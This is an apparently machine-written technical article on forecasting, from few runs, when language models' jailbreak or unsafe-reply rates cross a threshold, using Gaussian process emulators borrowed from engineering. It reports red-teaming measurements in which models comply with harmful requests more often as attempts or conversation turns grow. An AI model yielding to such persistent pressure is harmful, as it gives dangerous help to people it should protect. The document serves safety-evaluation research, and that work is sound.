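# Gaussian process emulation of AI safety-evaluation curves: forecasting when a failure rate crosses a threshold from a few runs

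## Failure curves, thresholds and Gaussian process emulators

In a safety evaluation of a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot), testers send the model harmful requests and count how often it complies. Large evaluations are expensive and slow, so decision-makers often have results from only a few runs. They may need to use those results to forecast when this failure rate will pass some limit, such as after how many attempts by an attacker or how many turns of a conversation.

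Engineers face a similar problem with physics codes that take hours to run. One of their tools is the Gaussian process emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the code that also estimates its own error. They use emulators to predict whole curves, such as the stability of a slope as it ages, and the date when a curve will reach a level that counts as failure. It is unclear whether this would work for language models. Nobody appears to have published a Gaussian process emulator of a jailbreak curve (a jailbreak is any trick that gets a model to give help its safety training should have made it refuse). The evidence therefore has to come from engineering emulators and recent measurements of how language models fail.

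The cost of a run varies widely. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tracked refusals by commercial models over time, puts one run at about $55 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly runs for a year on those two models and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in access fees. A laboratory could afford this, but it would be difficult for an academic group. Long conversations take more work. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) sampled 2,500 conversations for each pairing of a model with a harmful prompt. Each conversation contained 51 model replies, so one curve required generating and labelling 127,500 replies.

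### The pressure axis

A failure curve plots a failure rate against a pressure axis, which measures how hard or how long someone has pushed the model. Researchers use several such measures.

The simplest failure curve counts independent attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe each attempt as a pipeline: an attacker produces a prompt, the model responds, and a judge (a classifier, model or person) labels the response 1 if it is unsafe, meaning a jailbreak, and 0 if it is safe. The usual summary is the attack success rate at N attempts (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The model keeps no memory between attempts, so their order doesn't matter and N is only the number of attempts the attacker gets.

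Conversation turns behave differently, because earlier messages stay in the model's context. Salmani and Lewis had one copy of a model play a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal while a second copy answered, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every answer. Across three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and two prompts, the failure rate was 0% to 15% at the first reply, 39% to 62% at depth 11, and 56% to 85% at depth 101. Depth counts messages from both sides, so depth 101 is the 51st reply. Salmani and Lewis say they have not isolated the effect of length, because the number of turns, the accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier concessions all grow together.

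A failure curve can track how a model changes during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on harmless instruction data for five epochs (passes through the data). They saved a copy after each epoch and tested it on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, fine-tuning raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled, and after the first epoch that share either kept rising or stayed at its new level.

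Calendar time is another axis. Providers update models under unchanged names, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out, so a tester who queries the same name every month may be testing several models. The tester can choose where to measure on the other axes, but has to wait for later points on this one.

Pressure varies along a single curve. The inputs are the settings that distinguish one run from another: the model, the kind of request, the attack and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is). The ensemble is the set of runs, at chosen inputs, used to train an emulator.

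### Failure now, failure so far, and first failure

"Failure rate" can mean more than one thing in a conversation, and a forecast of when it will reach 60% means little until someone says which. Suppose a judge labels every reply, and write $Y_t = 1$ if reply $t$ is unsafe. The failure rate at turn $t$ is

$$r(t) = \Pr(Y_t = 1).$$

It can rise or fall, since a model that gave way at one turn may refuse at the next. The probability of at least one failure so far is

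$$F(t) = \Pr(Y_1 = 1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } Y_t = 1),$$

and it can only rise or stay level, because a later refusal doesn't take back an earlier answer. The time of first failure, $T$, is the smallest $t$ with $Y_t = 1$. It belongs to a single conversation and differs from one conversation to the next. The last two are linked: $F(t) = \Pr(T \le t)$.

A medical benchmark shows how far apart these can be. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. They tested eight models with the same user lines, for a total of 4,000 conversations. The figures marked "about" below are derived from their counts and are approximate because their judge also used a middle label for partial disclosures.

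| Share of conversations | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at this turn | 26.4% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| Unsafe at least once so far | 26.4% | about 66% | 71.6% |
| Unsafe for the first time, among those with no earlier unsafe reply | 26.4% | about 53% | about 17% |

The per-turn rate exceeds a 60% limit at turn 2 and falls back below it at turn 3. It never reaches a 70% limit, but the cumulative probability, calculated from the same models and conversations, reaches it at turn 3.

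The bottom row is what statisticians call the hazard, $h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t)$, the chance of failing now for a conversation that has held out until now. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, use it to study how long models stick to a correct answer when a user keeps pushing back. The probability of surviving to turn $t$ is a product of the chances of getting through each turn:

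$$1 - F(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

The hazard is easy to mistake for the per-turn rate. At turn 3 in Jamil and Schmitt's data, more than half of all replies were unsafe, but about nine in ten of those came from conversations that had already failed. The hazard fell to 17% because the conversations that had not yet failed were mostly the resistant ones.

The quantity to forecast depends on the harm. If a single answer does the damage (instructions for a weapon, say), the cumulative probability is the relevant one. If damage builds up with each bad answer, as it might with an AI companion that keeps encouraging someone's worst ideas, the per-turn rate is more informative. The distribution of $T$ is useful for deciding how long an evaluation needs to be. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), an evaluation of companion chatbots over up to seven turns, only 16.42% of the dialogues that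 went wrong did so at the first turn, and 43.56% first went wrong after the third, so a three-turn test would have missed them.

### Crossing times and censored runs

Let $p(t)$ be whichever failure curve is of interest, and let $c$ be the threshold. The crossing time is

$$t^* = \min\{\, t : p(t) \ge c \,\},$$

with $t^* = \infty$ if the curve never reaches $c$. For the cumulative curve $F$ this has a convenient reading. The first $t$ at which $F(t)$ reaches one half is the median time of first failure, and in general the crossing time at threshold $c$ is the $c$-quantile of $T$. So a method that predicts first-failure times and a method that predicts the cumulative curve are after the same number. No such shortcut exists for the per-turn rate.

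The definition refers to the true curve, but a tester has only estimates from a limited number of conversations, and the first estimate above the threshold tends to come too early. For example, if a model's true failure rate is 25% at every turn and the threshold is 30%, the true crossing time is infinite. If the tester runs 100 fresh conversations for each of 20 turns, each estimate has about a 15% chance of reaching 30% or more by luck, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 96%. Following the same 100 conversations through all 20 turns would correlate the errors and reduce this effect, but not eliminate it. A forecast therefore has to estimate when the underlying average curve crosses the threshold, not when the first high estimate appears.

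Averaging over different kinds of request causes a separate problem. A model might refuse request A until turn 4 and request B until turn 20, and always comply after that. The average of the two curves then reaches 50% at turn 4, while the average of the two crossing times is turn 12. Both numbers are correct, so anyone reporting one needs to specify which it is.

Many runs end before the failure rate crosses the threshold. Such a run is censored, meaning that it gives only a lower bound on the crossing time. In Salmani and Lewis, for example, Llama-3.2-3B on the second prompt had a failure rate of 39% at depth 11 (the sixth reply) and 56% at depth 101 (the 51st). With a threshold of 50%, their short experiment would have ended without a crossing, showing only that the crossing time lay beyond the sixth reply. Their long experiment puts the crossing between the sixth reply and the 51st, provided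 the curve climbs fairly steadily in between.

Single conversations have the same problem on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues tracked each conversation for at most eight follow-up questions and treated those with no error by then as censored. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents with up to ten attack plans per harmful task and set the time of first jailbreak to infinity when no plan worked within the budget, although the agent might still have been jailbroken if the search had continued.

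Dropping censored conversations would bias the estimate towards early failure, and counting them as failures at the last turn would be false. The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies to dialogues of up to ten turns. At each turn $i$ it takes the number of dialogues still under observation and not yet failed, $n_i$, and the number that fail at that turn, $d_i$, and multiplies the surviving fractions together:

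$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

A censored dialogue counts in $n_i$ only while it is observed. The estimate does not cover turns after the last one observed, which makes forecasting difficult.

### How a Gaussian process emulator works

The simulator is the expensive procedure, which in engineering is a physics code and here would be a full safety evaluation. O'Hagan (2004), in *Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs*, treats a simulator as a function $f$ from inputs $x$ to an output, and defines an emulator as a statistical approximation of $f$. For each input, an emulator gives a probability distribution for the output, whereas an ordinary approximation gives a single number. O'Hagan sets two requirements. At inputs where the simulator has already run, the emulator should return the known output with no uncertainty. At all other inputs, its mean should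 be a plausible interpolation or extrapolation, and the spread around the mean should be realistic. The second requirement is harder to check, and the main way to do so is to run the simulator at new inputs and compare the outputs with the emulator's predictions.

Emulation grew out of work in the 1980s on computer experiments. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, modelled a code's output as one realization of a random process, which let them predict the output with little computation and estimate the error of their predictions. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, extended the Bayesian version of this approach to fit a code's unknown settings to physical observations while allowing for the code itself to be wrong.

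The random process in question is usually a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and under a GP the function's values at those inputs have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix it completely, as Mohammadi, Challenor and Goodfellow (2018), in *Emulating dynamic non-linear simulators using Gaussian processes*, set out. The mean function $\mu(x)$ is the best guess at the output before any runs. The covariance function, or kernel, $k(x, x')$ specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs go together. The most common kernel, for a single input, is the squared exponential:

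$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x - x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance before any runs, and $\ell$ is the length scale, which controls how quickly the correlation between outputs falls as their inputs move apart. Outputs at inputs one length scale apart have correlation 0.61. At two length scales the correlation is 0.14, and at three it is about 0.01, so a run that far away provides almost no information. With several inputs, each usually gets its own length scale, and an input that hardly affects the output ends up with a long one.

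The kernel also determines how smooth the plausible functions are. Under the squared exponential, they have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption. The Matérn family is a common alternative with adjustable smoothness. One popular member allows functions that are differentiable only once, and the exponential kernel, the roughest of the usual choices, allows functions that are continuous but jagged everywhere.

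Now suppose there are $n$ runs at inputs $X$ with outputs $\mathbf{y}$. Write $K$ for the matrix of covariances among those runs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ for the list of covariances between the runs and a new input $x$. Conditional on the runs, the output at $x$ is normal with mean and variance

$$m(x) = \mu(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} \bigl(\mathbf{y} - \mu(X)\bigr),$$

$$s^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top} K^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x).$$

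The first line starts from the prior mean at the new input and adds a weighted sum of the differences between the runs' results and the mean function's predictions for them. Runs that correlate strongly with the new input get more weight, and $K^{-1}$ stops near-duplicate runs from counting twice. The second line starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the runs reduce it. The outputs $\mathbf{y}$ don't appear in this line, so once the kernel's parameters are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the runs were.

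With a single run, the formulas reduce to simple arithmetic. Suppose the prior variance is 1, the run's result is 1 unit above the mean, and its input has correlation 0.8 with the new setting (under the squared exponential, the two are about two-thirds of a length scale apart). The prediction for the new setting is then 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units above the mean. Its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. If the correlation were zero, the prediction would stay at the mean and the variance at 1. The same happens far beyond the data, where a GP's predictions return to the mean function with their original uncertainty.

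Analysts rarely know $\sigma^2$ and $\ell$ beforehand, so they estimate them from the runs, usually by maximum likelihood (choosing the values that make the observed outputs most probable) or by leaving runs out and predicting them from the rest. These estimates are unreliable when there are few runs. O'Hagan warns that if the estimated function is too smooth, the emulator will understate its uncertainty, and new runs will fall further from the predictions than that uncertainty implies.

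### When the simulator gives random answers

All of that assumed a simulator that gives the same output each time. Sacks and colleagues note in their abstract that rerunning the code with the same inputs gives identical observations. The MUCM toolkit, an online guide for modellers, also includes deterministic output among the conditions of the basic problem in its *Thread* on building an emulator. Language-model evaluations don't meet this condition, because each reply comes out safe or unsafe partly by chance, and the failure rate is an average of these binary outcomes.

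O'Hagan notes that, for random simulators, the random seed (the number that starts the random generator) can be treated as one more input. This works in principle but doesn't help much with language models, because an emulator learns from runs with nearby inputs, and seeds 42 and 43 aren't near each other in any useful sense. Even with a fixed seed, the answer may vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful prompts to four modest-sized models under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts didn't get the same label every time. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word and the seed should be irrelevant, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

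Fine-tuning adds randomness of its own. In the worst case Fraser and colleagues found, the same model trained on the same data for four epochs scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. If the limit were 0.8, whether the model crossed it would depend on the seed.

To account for noise in GP regression, Li and Wang (2025), in *Gaussian Processes Regression for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a noise variance $\nu^2$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so that $K$ becomes $K + \nu^2 I$ in both formulas. The emulator then no longer has to pass exactly through the data. In the single-run example, a noise variance of 0.25 lowers the prediction from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises the remaining variance from 0.36 to about 0.49, so the noisy run still reduces uncertainty, but by less than a noise-free run would.

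This term resembles the nugget, and people often use "nugget" for both. In the MUCM toolkit, the nugget is a small extra component that represents inputs left out of the emulator. It takes the same value whenever the emulator's inputs are the same, so repeated runs agree exactly. A language-model evaluation needs Li and Wang's noise instead, because it is drawn afresh for each observation and so allows two runs at identical settings to differ.

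The simple noise term is still only an approximation, because it assumes normal errors with the same variance everywhere, while the error in a measured failure rate depends on the rate itself. With 100 replies, the standard error is about 2 percentage points when the true rate is 5%, and 5 points when it is 50%. A GP can also predict rates below 0% or above 100%. A common fix is to put the GP on the log-odds of failure and treat the counts as binomial. This models the data more accurately, but the exact formulas no longer apply.

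An emulator is one of several ways to forecast a crossing. Its users predict the whole curve and read the crossing time off it, as *Bayesian Emulation of Geotechnical Deterioration Curves Using Quadratic and B-Spline Hierarchical Models* (2024) does for slopes along transport routes. Survival analysts like Li and colleagues instead model the time of failure directly. Where the pressure axis counts independent attempts, Feng and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from the probability of success on a single attempt, which leaves only a couple of parameters to estimate.

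The choice between them depends partly on smoothness. An emulator uses neighbouring runs to estimate the failure rate at untested inputs, and those runs are of little help if a small change in the inputs can make the rate jump. The choice also depends on how many runs there are and how noisy each one is. The MUCM toolkit repeats a common suggestion of ten runs per input variable for a first fit, but that is for simulators without noise. The hardest disagreement is about forecasting beyond the data, when no run has yet reached the threshold and the emulator's uncertainty is growing fastest.

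## The case for emulating the whole curve

A tester who predicts only the crossing time has to fix the threshold first. If a regulator later asks about 30% instead of 50%, the tester has to start again. With an emulator of the whole curve, the tester can choose or change the threshold after the last run.

Gu and Berger (2016), in *Parallel Partial Gaussian Process Emulation for Computer Models with Massive Output*, made this argument about volcanoes. They wanted to know how likely a flow of hot gas and rock was to reach each part of the island of Montserrat. Earlier studies had counted a flow more than one metre high as catastrophic, but Gu and Berger pointed out that policymakers might prefer a lower threshold, or a different measure such as damage to buildings. Their simulator, TITAN2D, takes up to two hours per run, so they emulated its entire output, which let them estimate the risk under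 whichever criterion policymakers chose.

As an invented example for a language model, suppose the odds of failure, $p/(1-p)$, are proportional to the number of turns and equal 1 at turn 20. The failure rate then reaches 10% at turn 3, 30% at turn 9, 50% at turn 20 and 70% at turn 47, and the tester can read all four crossing points off one fitted curve.

The curve also shows how a model approaches the threshold. A second model might also reach 50% at turn 20, but with odds of failure that grow with the fourth power of the number of turns. At turn 10, the first model already fails 33% of the time and the second only 6%. Routine monitoring would give plenty of warning about the first and very little about the second.

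A curve emulator can also make better use of runs that never crossed. Take two censored runs that both stop at turn 10, one with a failure rate of 33% and the other with 2%. Someone who records only crossing times can't tell them apart, whereas a curve emulator uses all ten measured rates from each. (Extending either curve to the threshold is a harder problem, which comes up later.)

Engineers have already combined runs that end at different times. In *Predicting Variable-Length Functional Outputs for Emulation of a Flight Simulator*, He, Lee and Davies used NASA's simulation of an adaptive flight controller for F-15 jets. A successful flight lasts 1,901 time steps, but the simulation stops early when the controller fails, in one case at about step 380. The researchers sorted the flights into four classes by length, because early failures looked different from later ones. They modelled the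 class, the length and the shape of the curve as functions of the controller's settings. A short run in their data meant that the controller had failed, whereas a short run in a safety evaluation is often one that the tester cut off, so its length may be unrelated to the model's behaviour.

The MUCM toolkit gives more qualified advice. If a user wants only one fixed function of the outputs, emulating that function directly is probably most efficient. Emulating all the outputs first is better if the user also wants the outputs themselves, or if the function depends on an extra variable. A threshold that might change is such a variable, so the case for emulating the whole curve is strongest when nobody has settled on a threshold.

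### Turning a curve into something a GP can predict

An ordinary GP emulator predicts one number per run, but a failure curve has a value at every point on the pressure axis. The table compares several ways statisticians handle this, using an invented ensemble of 50 runs, each measured at the same 50 turns. Most of the computation goes into inverting a covariance matrix, which takes work proportional to the cube of its number of rows.

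| Method | GPs to fit | Covariance matrix | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis as one more input | 1 | 2,500 × 2,500 | One kernel can describe change along the curve as well as between runs |
| One GP per turn, shared correlation | 50 | One 50 × 50 matrix for all | The inputs have the same length scales at every turn |
| Basis expansion with three basis curves | 3 | 50 × 50 each | Every curve is close to a weighted sum of the three |
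| Alignment by shift and scale | 3 | 50 × 50 each | All curves share one shape |
| One step ahead | 1 | 50 × 50, if each run supplies one step | The current state determines the next |

### The axis as one more input

The simplest method treats the turn number like any other input. A run at settings $x$ supplies 50 data points, from $(x, 1)$ to $(x, 50)$, and a single GP predicts the failure rate for any settings at any turn. Runs can have different lengths, and testers can measure them at different turns, so the method suits evaluations that end early.

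Going from 50 data points to 2,500 multiplies the work of inverting the matrix by 125,000, but an ordinary computer can still handle it. The usual objection to emulating the whole curve is the amount of computation. Hutchings, Bingham and Lawrence (2024), in *Fast Emulation and Modular Calibration for Simulators with Functional Response*, consider the method infeasible for long curves even with fairly small ensembles. Their own application had 500 time points per curve and 20,000 runs. Failure curves are far shorter and their ensembles far smaller, so the objection carries less weight here.

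Francom, Sansó and Kupresanin (2019), in *Landmark-based Emulation for Models with Misaligned Functional Response*, describe a shortcut for runs measured at the same points. It splits the kernel into a part for the inputs and a part for the axis:

$$k\bigl((x,t),(x',t')\bigr) = k_{\text{in}}(x,x')\,k_{\text{axis}}(t,t').$$

The computer can then work with two 50 × 50 matrices instead of one large one. Francom and colleagues warn that the assumption behind this can be a strong one. It makes the correlation between turns 5 and 10 the same for every model and every kind of request, which poorly describes an ensemble where some models fail gradually and others suddenly.

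Even without the shortcut, the axis needs its own kernel, because a curve that climbs steeply for ten turns and then levels off has no single length scale. Using $\log t$ in place of $t$ helps. When testers follow the same conversations through all 50 turns, the measurement errors at different turns are correlated, and a GP that treats them as independent will give uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

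### A separate GP at each turn

Another option is to fit a separate emulator for each turn. If each has its own length scales, this takes a lot of computing and ignores the connection between neighbouring turns. Gu and Berger's parallel partial emulator is a compromise in which each turn has its own mean function and variance, but all turns share one set of correlation parameters, estimated from all turns together.

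With a shared correlation matrix and the same regressors in every mean function, each run gets the same weight at every turn. Writing $\omega_i(x^*)$ for the weight of run $i$ when predicting for new inputs $x^*$, the predicted curve is

$$\hat p(x^*, t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i(x^*)\, p_i(t).$$

For example, if two runs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and failure rates of 20% and 50% at turn 10, the prediction for turn 10 is 32%. The weights are the same at turn 11, so the predicted curve is as smooth as the two runs' curves. If each turn had its own length scales, the weights would change from one turn to the next.

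This simple method did better than Gu and Berger expected, and usually better than fitting each location separately. In one illustration, 50 runs were enough to capture the main features of the flow height at 23,040 locations. Seidman and Spiller (2025), in *VPPE*, have since made the fitting much faster for large ensembles with almost no loss of accuracy. The speedup matters less for language-model evaluations, where the runs take far more computation than the fitting.

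Once the analyst has fixed the shared parameters, the emulator's errors at different turns are independent. That is fine for drawing an error bar at each turn, but it gives the wrong answer about when the curve first crosses the threshold. Suppose the emulator gives a 20% chance that the true curve is above the threshold at each of five neighbouring turns. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one crossing is 67%. If the emulator is too high or too low at all five turns together, as is more likely for a smooth curve, the chance is close to 20%. Simulating each turn separately would therefore produce crossing times that are too early.

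The standard form of the method also needs a measurement from every run at every turn. A 50-turn run that stopped at turn 10 is missing 40 measurements.

### Weighted sums of basis curves

Most people who emulate curves now use a basis expansion, according to Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*. They write that practitioners use parallel partial emulation less often because it is more complex and takes more computing. This is a little odd, since Gu and Berger designed it to be cheap. A basis expansion with principal components works as follows:

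1. Measure every run at the same turns, and subtract the average curve from each.
2. Find a few basis curves whose weighted sums come close to reproducing all the runs. Principal component analysis picks the pattern that accounts for most of the variation between runs, then the pattern that accounts for most of what remains, and so on.
3. Record the weights that reproduce each run.
4. Fit a GP to each weight as a function of the inputs.
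5. For new inputs, predict the weights, multiply the basis curves by them and add the average curve back.

In symbols,

$$y(x,t) = m(t) + \sum_{j=1}^{r} w_j(x)\,\phi_j(t) + \varepsilon(x,t),$$

where $m$ is the average curve, the $\phi_j$ are the basis curves, the $w_j$ are their weights and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the basis curves can't reproduce. The inputs affect only the weights and the remainder. If three basis curves are enough, the analyst has three numbers per run to emulate instead of 50.

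The basis can take other forms. According to Francom and colleagues, Bayarri and colleagues used wavelets (short, localized waves that can pick up sudden changes) in 2007, and Higdon and colleagues used principal components in 2008. The slope emulators mentioned earlier use quadratics and B-splines (smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces).

These methods also treat the remainder differently. Bayarri and colleagues ignored it, while Higdon and colleagues modeled it as Gaussian noise. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) mentions setting the noise variance to the share of variance that the basis leaves unexplained. For a crossing time, the remainder matters most near the threshold. If no combination of the basis curves can produce a sudden jump there, the predicted crossing will be wrong even if the GPs predict every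 weight perfectly.

Basis expansions can cope with noisy runs. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes an emulator trained on roughly 100 runs of an atmospheric model. Each run gives an average over a limited period, so the result depends partly on the simulated weather in that period. The emulator is meant to approximate the average over an infinitely long run. A failure rate measured from 100 conversations is similarly noisy, and the tester wants the rate that an unlimited number would give.

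A weighted sum of basis curves can fall, which is impossible for the probability of at least one failure so far. Francom and colleagues handle a similar constraint by drawing many curves from the emulator and discarding any that fall. This is efficient as long as few draws are discarded. If nearly all of them are, the emulator probably has a more fundamental problem.

The other concern is that analysts usually fit an independent GP to each weight. The justification is that principal component weights are uncorrelated across the ensemble, but *Basis Expansions for Black-Box Function Emulation*, an online derivation of the method, points out that this is only an average over all the inputs. The errors in two predicted weights may still be dependent for a particular new model. If the analyst chose the basis by hand, even the average correlation may be far from zero. Independent GPs often predict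 the height of a curve well enough, but they can badly misstate the uncertainty in a crossing time, as the worked example below shows.

### Curves with the same shape at different times

Weighted sums also struggle when curves change suddenly at different times. Suppose one model's failure rate jumps from 0% to 100% at turn 4 and another's does so at turn 20. For a new model halfway between them, the average of the two curves is 50% from turn 4 to turn 19, a rate neither model ever had. A single jump around turn 12 would be a more sensible guess.

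Alignment methods can produce that guess. Sergienko, Gamboa and Busby (2013), in *Shape invariant model approach for functional data analysis*, assume that every run is a shifted and scaled copy of one common curve $f$:

$$y_i(t) = \alpha_i\, f(t - \theta_i) + \nu_i.$$

$\theta_i$ moves the curve along the axis, $\alpha_i$ stretches it vertically and $\nu_i$ moves it up or down. They estimate these three parameters for each run, fit a GP to each parameter, and use the predicted values to move and stretch the common curve for new inputs.

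The test used a simulated underground store of carbon dioxide, in which pressure above 158 bars could cause a leak. The ensemble had 30 runs covering 55 years. The method took 50 seconds, compared with about four and a half minutes for fitting a separate GP for every year, but it was slightly less accurate. The extra accuracy expected from aligning badly shifted curves did not appear in this test.

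Francom and colleagues allow more flexible timing. They worked with 24,440 runs of a nuclear fusion simulation in which energy production rises, slows, rises again to a peak and then falls. In each run they marked four landmarks (the start, the slowing, the peak and the end) and stretched the time axis so the landmarks lined up. They then modelled the aligned curves and the landmark times. On 100 held-out runs, all six versions of their emulator generally predicted the shape and timing well.

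The point where a failure curve crosses the threshold could serve as a landmark for aligning it with others. But a run that never crossed has no such landmark, and those are the runs that curve emulation was supposed to make usable. Aligning the curves also depends on the models failing in much the same way, because a curve with a single jump is not a shifted copy of one that climbs slowly.

### One step at a time

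Dynamic emulators predict the next step instead of the whole curve. The analyst trains a GP on pairs of consecutive states to predict each state from the one before it, then builds the curve by feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

After the first step, each input is a prediction with some error. Heo (2025), in *Fast and accurate emulation of complex dynamic simulators*, calculates exactly how the mean and variance pass from one step to the next, which avoids simulating thousands of possible paths. Heo warns that small early errors can build up over a long forecast. For example, if each step enlarged the error by 10%, an error of 1 percentage point would grow to almost 7 points after 20 steps.

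The method relies on the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. This makes sense for a physics simulator whose equations work this way, but a failure rate isn't the full state of a set of conversations. Suppose two models have each failed in 40% of conversations by turn 6. For the first model, the other 60% might never fail, so the cumulative rate stays at 40%. For the second, every conversation might have the same 8% chance of failing at each turn, so the rate rises to about 45% at turn 7. An emulator given only the 40% rate can't distinguish these cases. Adding the model and request as inputs would help, but one-step emulation still looks like the least suitable of these methods for failure rates.

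### Why rates belong on the logit scale

Emulating the log-odds, or logit, avoids the impossible rates mentioned earlier:

$$\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and rates of 5% and 95% have logits of about −2.9 and 2.9. Any real number converts back to a rate between 0% and 100%. The logit scale also suits rare failures, because doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the logit. A rise from 1% to 2% is therefore about as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 67%.

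Fisher, Boys and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter inference for a stochastic kinetic model of expanded polyglutamine proteins*, used this approach in a study related to Huntington's disease. Their simulator follows proteins in a single cell and gives random results. They wanted the probability that a cell would be dead, or contain a clump of protein, at particular times. For each combination of settings they ran the simulator 1,000 times, found the proportion $\hat p$ of runs with that outcome, and converted it to an empirical logit:

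$$\log\frac{\hat p + 0.5/n}{1 - \hat p + 0.5/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of simulations. The small added terms keep the result finite when the outcome happens never or every time. They then fitted GPs to these logits.

The sampling variance of an empirical logit is about $1/\{n\hat p(1-\hat p)\}$. With 1,000 simulations, this gives a standard error of 0.06 at a rate of 50% and 0.32 at a rate of 1%. Noise on the logit scale is therefore largest for rare and near-certain outcomes, whereas on the original scale it is largest near 50%. The formula let Fisher and colleagues add the sampling variance to the emulator's variance when comparing their model with laboratory data.

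They found it difficult to choose a suitable kernel over time, so they built 24 emulators, one for each combination of outcome, experimental condition and time point. Checks against new simulations showed no strong departures from the normal distribution the method assumes.

Low failure rates would be harder to handle in safety testing. Fisher and colleagues dropped settings that gave proportions below 1% or above 99%, partly because these didn't fit their experimental data. A well-defended language model may start below 1%, and its early turns are part of the curve. If none of 100 replies is unsafe, the empirical logit corresponds to a rate of about 0.5%, but the variance formula divides by zero. Modelling the counts as binomial avoids this.

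The mean failure rate differs from the rate obtained by converting the mean logit. With a mean logit of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, for example, the median failure rate is 4.7% but the mean is about 7%. As an alternative to its main method, *Sequential Design for the Efficient Estimation of Offshore Structure Failure Probability* (Speers, Jonathan and Tawn, 2025) describes a GP on the logit of the probability that a sea state causes an offshore structure to fail, and it corrects for this difference. Crossing times don't need the correction, because a rate is above 50% exactly when its logit is above 0.

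### From a curve to a crossing time

A curve emulator still has to deliver a crossing time with an honest margin of error. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the failure curve for a new model has the form

$$\operatorname{logit} p(t) = a + b\log t.$$

This is a basis expansion on the logit scale with two basis curves, a constant and $\log t$, whose coefficients are $a$ and $b$. The emulator predicts $a = -3$ with a standard error of 0.3, and $b = 1$ with a standard error of 0.1. At the predicted values, the failure rate at the first turn is about 5%, and the odds of failure grow in proportion to the number of turns.

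For a threshold $c$, setting $p(t^*) = c$ and rearranging gives

$$\log t^* = \frac{\operatorname{logit} c - a}{b}.$$

With a threshold of 50%, $\operatorname{logit} c = 0$, so $\log t^* = (0 + 3)/1 = 3$ and $t^*$ is about 20 turns.

To find the uncertainty, write $L$ for $\log t^*$ and see how it responds to small errors. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives $-1/b$, and with respect to $b$ gives $-L/b$. Errors $\delta a$ and $\delta b$ therefore shift $L$ by about $-(\delta a + L\,\delta b)/b$. Squaring this and taking the average gives

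$$\operatorname{var}(\log t^*) \approx \frac{\operatorname{var}(a) + L^2\operatorname{var}(b) + 2L\operatorname{cov}(a,b)}{b^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the curve's height (in logits) at the crossing point, and $b$ is the curve's slope there. So the crossing time is hard to predict when the height is uncertain or the curve is shallow, because on a shallow curve a small error in height changes the crossing time a lot.

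If the errors in $a$ and $b$ are independent, the variance is $0.09 + 9 \times 0.01 = 0.18$, and the standard deviation is 0.42. A 95% interval for $\log t^*$ runs from 2.17 to 3.83, so the interval for $t^*$ is roughly 9 to 46 turns.

Now suppose the errors have a correlation of −0.8. The covariance is $-0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = -0.024$, which reduces the variance to $0.18 - 0.144 = 0.036$. The interval shrinks to roughly 14 to 29 turns, even though the predictions and standard errors for $a$ and $b$ are the same.

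Fitting a line to measured rates should give a negative correlation. The intercept $a$ is the line's height at turn 1, and most of the data come later. If the fitted line is too steep, it has to start too low to pass through the middle of the data, so the errors in slope and intercept largely cancel there. In this example they cancel best around turn 11, fairly close to the crossing.

The correlation could also be positive. Models that fail more often at the first turn might also deteriorate faster, and an emulator that underestimates one parameter for a new model would then tend to underestimate the other. With a correlation of +0.8, the interval is roughly 7 to 61 turns. Independent GPs for $a$ and $b$ would give 9 to 46 whatever the correlation, which is much too wide for the negative correlation and too narrow for the positive one.

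### When the curve may be flat
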